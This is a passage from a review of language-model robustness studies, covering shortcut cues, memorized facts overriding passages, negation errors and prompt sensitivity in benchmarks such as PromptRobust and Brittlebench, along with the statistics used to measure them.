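Results differed between tasks even when the edits were nearly the same. Otmakhova and colleagues describe the results for names and for pronouns as almost unrelated, since an edit that caused trouble in one task often caused little in the other. For names, the most revealing edit replaced people and places with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data. This changed every model's results, but in most cases the models identified the new names better than the old ones. The study's measure of instability counts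 such improvements too. In ENTRED and DREB, by contrast, performance on relation extraction fell sharply after names were replaced, so identifying an unfamiliar name is evidently a different skill from working out how the person it refers to is related to someone else.

They also found no correlation between a model's ability to use a linguistic feature in its own writing and its robustness to that feature in a task. A model that writes correct negations may still misread them, so asking it to produce a feature doesn't replace testing it on inputs that contain the feature.

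Each kind of edit has only about 100 items per task. If a model's correctness changes on 15 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, so modest differences between two models on one kind of edit mean little. GPT-4o wrote the edits and was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage.

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed so far covers all four tasks. Combining their results would not update the 2023 comparison, because the studies used different models, edits and scores.

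## Which failures recur across the tasks, and why?

Mistakes can be compared across tasks, even though score drops can't be ranked together. BiDAF answered with a quarterback's name from an added sentence, BERT labeled almost any hypothesis built from the premise's words as entailed, and a relation extractor assigned a religion to a woman who had refused to convert. Each model relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in most of its training data without being a reason for it.

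The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces such correlations to a third factor that carries information about both the text and the label. In SNLI, that factor is the crowdworker's assignment, which fixes the label and influences the worker's choice of words.

### When is a word a shortcut?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is a shortcut. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, makes any label more likely than another. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. Their example is "amazing" in a film review. The word usually accompanies praise, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader takes the context into account.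 A classifier that relies on the word alone has learned only how reviewers tend to use it.

Real datasets depart from this ideal because people's habits shape them. Gardner and colleagues model these habits as selective rejection. A person draws examples from a balanced supply and, whenever a certain word appears with a negative label, discards the example with probability r. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with a positive label is 1 / (2 − r), which is 56% if r is 0.2 and 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50%, but makes the imbalance easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

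Their statistical test uses this formula:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under one label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. In the earlier count by Poliak and colleagues, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, which gives a z of 12. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a z of only 2.4. But a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them under one label, has a z of 5.7, although that share is only slightly above chance.

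Earlier lists ranked cue words by how strongly each was associated with one label, so they missed common words with a weak association. The z-test finds many of these in SNLI. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for neutral, presumably because workers often made a sentence neutral by adding a reason.

Models also learn slight correlations between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model gave each label a higher probability for the 50 words with the highest z-scores for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The effect may be different in full sentences, because single-word inputs are very unlike real ones.

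In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects to treating all of these correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "The pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. It is also easy to imagine customers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine customers who use "amazing" as a criticism. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data.

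Eisenstein illustrates the point with a small artificial grammar, in which each sentence consists of a food, a linking phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α) / 2, or 80% if α is 0.6. Balancing the data so that α is zero removes the correlation between "pizza" and positive sentiment. The correlation with "delicious" is much harder to remove, because dissatisfied customers would have to write "isn't delicious" as often as satisfied ones write "is delicious". Even then, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would still reverse the opinion. Counting words therefore can't show which correlations are harmful unless someone also knows which words should affect the answer.

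Despite Eisenstein's objection, the z-test is still useful for finding words that a model may be using as shortcuts. A tester can then replace each word and check whether the correct answer changes. If it doesn't but the model's answer does, the model is using a shortcut.

This check doesn't work for every cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant cues, such as a director's name in a film review, from necessary ones, such as "not" in an NLI hypothesis. A model should ignore the director's name but has to use "not", even though "not" alone doesn't determine the label. Removing "not" usually changes the correct answer, so a changed prediction doesn't show whether the model relies too heavily on the word. Testing for that requires examples that share the cue but have different labels. HANS provides these for word overlap, which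 is also a necessary cue because replacing a shared word often destroys an entailment.

Examples built to test whether a model relies on a shortcut inevitably differ from its training data in other ways, which can distort the result. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. It got 56.2% of these pairs right in HANS but 93.6% in MNLI's development set. BERT got 12.9% right in HANS and 82.5% in the MNLI set. The HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so much of the failure on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than from overlap alone.

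The theory also helps explain why the reversed film reviews contained shortcuts of their own. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong simplifying assumptions, that editing a biased dataset removes its single-word correlations only if about half of the edits change the label. If every edit does, a word that the editors leave in place becomes a cue for the opposite label, as "horror" did. They checked this on two contrast sets from 2020. In IMDB, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many suspicious words as the originals. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the median word appeared with a changed label in 43% of edits, and almost all the correlations disappeared.

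### Memory that overrides the text

A language model may also answer from facts it learned in training, even when the passage contradicts them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested this with questions whose answer is a name, date or number, replacing that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model answered "Germany", although the passage supports "Taiwan".

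They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If pₒ is the share of questions on which it keeps the original answer and pₛ the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ). The main model was T5, which writes its own answer instead of copying a span. They fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, first normally and then with altered passages added to the training data:

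| Questions | Memorization ratio, normal training | With altered passages added |
|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New, but with an answer that occurs in the training set | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New, with an answer that doesn't | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| From NewsQA, a set of questions on news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The low ratio for unseen answers suggests that T5 mostly reproduced its fine-tuning data rather than facts from pretraining. As the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio for seen answers rose from under 15% to at least 50%. The ratio for unseen answers also rose at the largest size.

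The model could learn to ignore the passage during training because a search program had supplied the training passages, and some of them did not contain the answer. The worse these passages were, the higher the memorization ratio. Models trained to copy a span from passages that always contained the answer had a ratio near zero.

The memorization ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and these were common. T5 rarely gave the substitute for more than half of the questions. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the other answers and found that 47.5% did not appear in the passage. For example, when a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Some of these errors come from the test itself. People picked the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91% of the originals.

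Keeping the memorized answer can also be sensible. When text such as a person's name replaced a number or date, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This would be an error in a summary of the document, but it might help a user who wants the true answer.

Prompted models show a similar problem in natural language inference. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B with four worked examples in the prompt. In their main dataset, Levy/Holt, the premise and the hypothesis mention the same two things but connect them differently. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the premise with a random one about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", which does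 not entail the hypothesis. Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown.

When GPT-3.5 considered the hypothesis true, it answered "entailment" in 41.3% of the random-premise cases, compared with 18.8% otherwise. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to give this answer when it considered the hypothesis true, and PaLM was 2.0 times as likely. These answers were counted as errors, but some were correct because 9.6% of the random premises still entailed the hypothesis. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered its two rates to 39.0% and 17.6%, so their ratio stayed about the same.

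Names seem to trigger the model's memory. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in both sentences with others of the same type, which leaves the label unchanged. The share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognized fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rare names and to 55.3% with common ones. Common names also hurt LLaMA and PaLM more than rare ones did. This may be because a model can recognize a made-up claim about Helsinki's exports as false but can't judge a claim about an obscure person.

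McKenna and colleagues measured the effect by separating items on which relying on remembered facts gives the correct label from items on which it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. LLaMA's score fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM's from 79.1 to 31.5. On RTE-1, an older dataset with more varied sentences, PaLM's score fell by less than 4 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the dataset. A smaller test with GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

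A model that relies on remembered facts resembles a hypothesis-only baseline, since both judge the hypothesis without the premise. But *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the baseline learns from flaws in a training set, while the reliance on remembered facts comes from pretraining. LLaMA and PaLM showed this reliance without any fine-tuning, so better-written NLI datasets would not remove it.

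Replacing the names with placeholders such as "location X" kept the three models from relying on memory but exposed a different shortcut. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a hypothesis that didn't follow from the premise if its wording was more common than the premise's. Favoring more common wording often gives the right answer because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "run" is more common than "sprint", and anyone who sprints also runs.

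*A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) treats the effect of names in relation extraction and reading comprehension as a single problem. Its method keeps some information about a name but obscures which entity it refers to. In a model whose internals are accessible, it replaces the name's vector with the centre of a region spanned by similar names, so Baltimore would become something like an average American city. For GPT-3.5, it replaces the name in the text with a placeholder and describes the placeholder in the prompt.

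On unfamiliar data, this intervention raised RoBERTa's relation extraction score by 5.7 points and SpanBERT's reading comprehension score by 9.1. GPT-3.5's exact-match score on reading comprehension was up to 20.5 points higher than with the best alternative method, and its memorization ratio on relation extraction fell by up to 17.6 points. The improvement in both tasks is evidence that the failures share a cause.

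In 2025, Mensah and colleagues retested the method on TACRED with replaced names. It raised RoBERTa's F1 by 6 points, close to the original gain, but LUKE's by only 1. LUKE also lost 2.5 points on the original names. Hiding the names completely made both models worse, even on the replaced names. Names therefore carry useful information, such as what kind of organization a sentence is about, as well as misleading associations.

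Longpre and colleagues' substitutions have since become a standard test for large language models, used for example in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024). But a high score doesn't prove careful reading, because a model that copies any suitable name from the passage would also score well. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues found this behaviour in 2022. When they altered some of a set of passages so that the altered ones no longer supported an answer, the models were mostly unaffected by the change and still returned a candidate name from the passages.

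### Negation

Models make two opposite mistakes with negation. In SNLI, they can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, whatever else the sentence contains. In other tests, they answer as if "not" were missing. For example, BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog", an early result that Rezaei and Blanco (2025) recall in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*.

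Training on the standard NLI datasets does little to teach models how to handle negation. About a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, but Hossain and colleagues found in 2020 that negations are rare in these datasets and that removing one often leaves the label unchanged. They therefore took 500 premise-hypothesis pairs each from RTE, SNLI and MNLI, and made three new pairs from each by negating the main verb of the premise, of the hypothesis, or of both. People then labelled the new pairs.

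A sample pair from SNLI shows why it is useful to test negation in the hypothesis, in the premise and in both. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". Negating only the hypothesis produces a contradiction. Negating only the premise makes the pair neutral, since dogs that aren't running through a field may be indoors or out. Negating both also makes it neutral. A model that equates "not" with contradiction would get only one of the three right.

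CondaQA (Ravichander et al., 2022) tests negation in question answering. It has 14,182 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia passages and covers over 200 ways of expressing negation, including "unlucky", "a lack of" and "instead of". Crowdworkers edited each passage in three ways: rewording the negated statement without changing its meaning, changing which part of the sentence the negation applied to, and removing the negation. Each question comes with up to four passages, including the original. Group consistency, a form of worst-case accuracy, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on every passage.

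The best fine-tuned model in Rezaei and Blanco's comparison, the three-billion-parameter UnifiedQA-v2, had an accuracy of 73.3% but a group consistency of only 42.2%. RoBERTa scored 54.1% and 13.6%. UnifiedQA answered 72.8% of the questions correctly for both the original and the reworded passage, but only 57.2% for both the original and the passage without the negation. It handled changes in wording much better than changes in meaning, as one would expect if it often overlooked the negation.

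Rezaei and Blanco tried to correct this with further pretraining. They took pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences, added or removed a negation in the second sentence of some pairs, and trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognize which second sentences had been changed. The larger version of BERT improved from 48.5% to 51.9% in accuracy. Its group consistency rose from 3.6% to 11.1%, which means it still failed on at least one version of almost nine questions in ten.

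Newer and larger models still have trouble. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six datasets. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city would be a suitable answer. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, which was between about a third and just over half of them. The table shows how often each model then repeated its original answer, in percent. The "all" column averages over all the datasets a model took:

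| Model | Factual recall | Logical reasoning | Questions about images | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.4 | 49.1 | 28.9 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.6 | 64.7 | 40.8 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.5 | 43.5 | 25.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.4 | 53.7 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6 | 49.3 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46.1 | 56.1 | 39.3 | 47.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.9 | 52.1 | – | 54.0 |
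| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 70.5 | – | 71.1 |

The rates range from 37% to 71% overall, but image questions lower the average for most of the models that can process images. On text alone, the rates range from 44% to 71%, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 45% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 58%. Yoon and colleagues checked that the negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some models may have treated the "not" as a mistake and answered the question without it. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models misread negation in ordinary text.

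When the models did change their answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases. Yoon and colleagues examined how four of the open models produce it, mainly Gemma 3 12B, by altering parts of the network and observing the effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the negation shifts the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift has three effects later in the network:

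- Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, draw less on words such as "Spain", from which the model retrieves "Madrid".
- Other heads draw more on words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category.
- Certain neurons promote a favourite member of that category, such as Paris, mostly regardless of which answer the model has to avoid.

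Nothing in this process reliably checks the new answer against the old one. The models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and when it was the favourite. In one attention head, the weight on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model suppresses the original answer too weakly, but their interventions suggest that promoting an alternative matters more. Completely removing what the selected heads took from words like "Spain" left 94.9% of the model's repeated answers in place. Doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons left only 58.6%.

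Because negation errors are linked to confidence, they are also linked to memorization. On factual recall questions, the answer a model fails to reject is one it has memorized, so this part of the test measures both mishandled negation and reliance on memory. Answers in CondaQA depend on the passage, so errors there are better evidence of trouble with negation itself.

Training a model to handle negation can teach it a new shortcut. After Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on sample answers to negated questions, it changed its answer in 96.8% of cases on the dataset it had trained on, up from 58.1%. But it had learned to repeat a few stock answers rather than to exclude the original one. When the correct answer to the original question was also the answer the model gave most often to negated questions, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

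### The failures by task

In the table below, "strong" means large effects appear in several models or tests, and "weak" means effects are small, uncertain or limited to one kind of test. "Not examined" means none of the studies discussed so far tested for the failure, so it may well occur.

| Failure | Question answering | Natural language inference | Sentiment analysis | Relation extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
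| Part of the input suffices | Weak for SQuAD; strong for some fill-in-the-blank tests | Strong: up to 72% accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Strong when a test names a target: BERT scored 81% without it | Strong for the types of the two names; weaker for the names themselves |
| Word overlap | Strong in fine-tuned models | Strong, though unfamiliar grammar explains part of it | Doesn't apply, because there is no second text to match | Doesn't apply; the nearest equivalent is reacting to any mention of an event |
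| Remembered facts | Strong in fine-tuned models | Strong in prompted models from 2023 | Weak: swapping names in film reviews changes little | Strong in fine-tuned models |
| Negation | Strong in fine-tuned models; recent models fail on questions without a passage | Strong as a false cue for contradiction | Strong in short template sentences; weak in real reviews | Not examined |
| Irrelevant text | Strong, including in reasoning models from 2025 | Strong in fine-tuned models and GPT-3.5 | Weak: added summaries cost most models little | Weak: an added clause hurt fine-tuned models, but GPT-3.5 scored too low to judge |

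## How much do the wording and format of the prompt matter?

A prompted model can fail even when the passage, review or sentence it has to judge is unchanged. Its input also contains an instruction, the names of the allowed labels, and sometimes worked examples or a list of options, all of which the tester has to choose. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists earlier studies in which predictions changed with the label names, the prompt format, and the choice and order of the examples. One such failure is GPT-3.5's tendency to answer "neutral" on film reviews when only two labels are allowed.

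The wording and format of a prompt can have a very large effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cao and colleagues, who found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with the worst scoring 9.4%.

### Damaged instructions

A tester normally uses one instruction for a whole dataset, so a bad instruction can spoil every item at once. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first called PromptBench, therefore attacked the instruction and left the items alone. For each dataset they wrote ten instructions that describe the task and ten that give the model a role, such as translator. They tried each with no examples and with three, and attacked the three best of each kind. Their seven attacks make four kinds of change:

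- Two attacks add typing errors.
- Two replace words with similar ones. One of them is TextFooler, the synonym search that Jin and colleagues used on reviews.
- Two add irrelevant text to the end, either random strings of letters and digits or the tautologies from Naik and colleagues' stress tests.
- One uses instructions written in six other languages and translated into English.

Zhu and colleagues report the relative drop in score. The table gives it for three of their datasets, in percent, averaged over attacks and prompts:

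| Model | SST-2 (sentiment) | MNLI (inference) | SQuAD 2.0 (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| UL2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 13 | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 24 | −3 | 27 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 24 | 32 | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 83 | 67 | – |

Replacing words lowered performance the most, by an average of 25% to 35% on these datasets. Adding irrelevant text lowered it by 10% to 22% on SST-2 and MNLI but by only 2% on SQuAD 2.0.

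For the three models that Zhu and colleagues attacked directly on all three datasets, the average drop is 8% for sentiment, 9% for inference and 12% for reading comprehension. The order is reversed in the averages over all attacks, which are 25% for sentiment, 23% for inference and 12% for reading comprehension. However, the last of these averages excludes Vicuna and Llama 2, which were left out of the SQuAD test because their output was meaningless.

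Vicuna's result on SST-2 is probably a poor measure of its ability to classify sentiment. After a relative drop of 83%, its average accuracy was at most 17%, whereas a program that always answers "positive" would get about half of the items right. Unless Vicuna systematically swapped the two labels, it must usually have given neither.

Zhu and colleagues couldn't afford to attack GPT-4 directly, so they tested it with the adversarial instructions that had worked against ChatGPT. Such instructions transfer poorly between models. Those found against ChatGPT lowered the scores of Flan-T5-large and UL2 by at most 8%, so a direct attack on GPT-4 might have lowered its scores more. Even so, GPT-4's scores fell more than ChatGPT's on SST-2 and SQuAD 2.0, although Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as more robust on every task.

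The losses also varied widely. Typing errors from one attack lowered SST-2 scores by 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so some edits must have ruined the prompt while others did almost nothing. Adding three examples to the prompt reduced the losses, from 16–20% to 6–7% on SQuAD 2.0 and by smaller amounts on the other two datasets. The examples show the task and the answer format, so the model relies less on the instruction.

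### The same sentence as a question or as a classification

Attacks look for the worst wording. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, instead compared ordinary ones. They took 1,000 examples from each of four relation extraction datasets and presented every example in two forms. In the question-answering form, the model chooses among statements such as "Richard Gage is the employee of American Institute of Architects". In the relation extraction form, it chooses among labels such as "per:employee_of". Each form had four wordings of the instruction. The table gives the mean F1 over the four wordings and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between them:

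| Model | TACRED, as questions | TACRED, as relations | Re-TACRED, as questions | Re-TACRED, as relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 51.6 ± 1.8 | 55.7 ± 2.1 | 65.1 ± 1.0 | 50.6 ± 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 53.2 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 2.4 | 66.8 ± 1.3 | 49.8 ± 3.8 |
| T0++ 11B | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 47.0 ± 0.7 | 31.5 ± 2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 25.5 ± 1.7 | 19.0 ± 2.4 | 42.7 ± 4.0 | 18.5 ± 2.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 18.2 ± 4.1 | 38.2 ± 3.8 | 36.2 ± 2.0 |
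| WizardLM-13B | 27.3 ± 4.1 | 22.1 ± 1.2 | 48.2 ± 1.8 | 27.6 ± 2.2 |

Changing the format usually mattered much more than rewording the instruction. On Re-TACRED, Flan-T5-11B scored 17 points lower when the same sentences were presented as a relation extraction task, while the standard deviation of its scores across wordings was below 4 points in both formats.

Ni and colleagues attribute the gap to training, since all six models had been trained on question answering but not on relation extraction. The wording of the relations could also explain it, because the question form writes each relation as a full sentence with the names filled in, while the other form uses terse database labels. Using those full sentences with the relation extraction instruction would distinguish between the two explanations.

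Alpaca's smaller spread on Re-TACRED in the relation form is not evidence of robustness, because its score there is less than half as high. In the relation form, the scores of the larger Flan-T5-11B varied more between wordings than those of Flan-T5-3B on all four datasets, though four wordings give only a rough estimate of the spread.

All six models had been trained to follow written instructions, and later papers disagree on how much this training helps. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that it raises average scores but leaves sensitivity to the prompt largely unchanged. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that almost all models with this training are less sensitive than their counterparts without it on ARC, the science test.

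### The order and labels of the options

When a model picks from a list, it may favour a position, such as the first option, or a symbol, such as the letter A. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) cites earlier studies that support each possibility. Shuffling the options under fixed letters can't separate the two, because whatever comes first is always labelled A. The tester also has to change or remove the letters.

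Kodavali and Singh also replace options. In one physics question, a model correctly chose "cold atomic interstellar medium". When they reordered the options and replaced a wrong one with "All of the above", the model chose "All of the above" instead. Because they made both changes at once, this example doesn't show which one misled the model.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. However, they trace much of this sensitivity to the scoring method, which compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options. When a second language model instead judged whether the full replies were correct, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy over twelve prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5.

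Individual answers were less stable than the averages. People checked the replies to 50 questions per dataset under all twelve prompts. On NarrativeQA, which tests comprehension of long texts, GPT-4.1 mini answered 34% of the questions correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others.

### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured both kinds of instability on more recent models. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they changed the question itself and not the instruction. They used 15 perturbations in four groups:

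- **Word-level changes:** typing errors, dropped small words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both the start and the end.
- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

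They applied these to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. None of them is a standard dataset for the four tasks, although LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short texts. The table gives average accuracy without examples in the prompt, followed by the drop in points under the most harmful perturbation in each group:

| Model | Unchanged | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases | Mean of the four drops |
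|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.72 |
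| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 |

The last column overstates the effect of a typical perturbation because it averages only the worst result from each group. Averaged over all 15 perturbations, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 1.5 points and GPT-5 about 4.1. GPT-5 might do better with its full reasoning switched on, though step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only slightly, reducing its average loss on the three most harmful word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

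Word-level changes lowered every model's performance, but Romanou and colleagues gave each word a 50% chance of receiving a typing error, which is far more errors than most users make. The questions still stayed answerable. A language model classified 99.8% of 2,400 altered questions as keeping all crucial information, and it agreed with human annotators in 94% of cases. Tran's judge approved far fewer texts with word-level noise, but Tran used a stricter criterion, requiring each text to keep the same meaning.

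The largest drop reported in Romanou and colleagues' abstract, about 21%, matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the question. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of 21.6 points, or about half its original score. Guessing among four options would give 25%. With examples in the prompt, adding the quotation marks lowered accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below chance. Romanou and colleagues accepted an answer only if it was inside a special tag, so the quotation marks may often have kept the model from producing the tag.

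Missing tags may also explain part of Claude's losses. The three word-level changes used in the reasoning experiment lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results but only 2.8 in the reasoning experiment, which excluded questions where no answer could be extracted. The comparison is rough because the main results weight all six benchmarks equally, while the reasoning experiment pools the questions.

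Romanou and colleagues also tested two benchmarks without answer options. On HumanEval, where the model writes a program, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied misplaced spaces from the prompt into its code. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while additions raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

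### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results to measure how much a model fails on the same items in every version, and how much the items it fails on change with the version.

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of item i that the model gets right, and let a be the model's overall accuracy, the average of pᵢ over all items. Because every score is 0 or 1, the variance across all answers is a(1 − a), and the variance within item i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

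The average variance within items is a minus the average of pᵢ². The variance of pᵢ between items is the average of pᵢ² minus a². When the two are added, the average of pᵢ² cancels out and a − a² remains, which is the total variance:

a(1 − a) = average of (pᵢ − a)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is item difficulty, which is large if the model always gets some items right and others wrong. The second is prompt sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues call its share of the total variance the brittleness score.

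Models A and B each scored 80% on all five variants, so both have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For A, pᵢ is 1 for 80 items and 0 for the other 20, so the second term is zero and all the variance comes from the items. For B, pᵢ is 0.8 for every item, so the first term is zero and all the variance comes from the prompts. A's brittleness score is 0% and B's is 100%.

The score was around 50% for most of the open models in Brittlebench, and lower, but above 25%, for the two commercial models. For example, a model with an accuracy of 80% and a score of 50% has a prompt term of 0.08. If someone draws a version of the same question at random twice, the model has a 16% chance, twice the prompt term, of getting one draw right and the other wrong.

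However, a much more stable model can have the same score. Suppose a model always gets 96 of 100 items right and gets the other four right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 98%, its total variance is 0.0196 and its prompt term is 0.01, so its brittleness is 51%. But two random draws would disagree only 2% of the time. Comparing brittleness scores between models with different accuracies can therefore mislead, and the prompt term is the better guide to how often answers change.

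Guessing also raises the brittleness score, because a model that guesses changes its answers arbitrarily. If it guesses at random on every item, pᵢ is about 0.25 everywhere and its brittleness is close to 100%. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance came from the prompts. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models have reached similar levels on these benchmarks, so robustness is the main remaining difference between them. Guessing may also contribute to the result on GPQA, because its graduate-level questions are very hard.

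The score also doesn't show whether one perturbation causes all the errors. A model C that gets every item right in four variants and every item wrong in the fifth would have the same accuracy and brittleness as B, but its developers could fix it by removing one kind of formatting. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts as prompt sensitivity. They therefore treat the prompt term as an upper limit on that sensitivity.

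### Can rankings survive when scores fall?

In Brittlebench, a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Rankings stayed fairly stable in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, while the answer options and their order stayed the same. One of the benchmarks, RACE, tests reading comprehension with passages from English exams.

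Most scores fell when the questions were paraphrased. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, five did about equally well and one did worse. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the first paraphrase, although the figure for the original questions probably includes some training questions. Depending on the benchmark, 15% to 30% of the questions received more than one answer across the six wordings, and RACE was among the least consistent benchmarks.

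Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the paraphrases themselves. Lunardi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", and they leave a manual check of the paraphrases to future work. They suggest that models had memorized the original wording of older benchmarks, but the correlation between a benchmark's age and the number of models that lost accuracy is weak and not significant.

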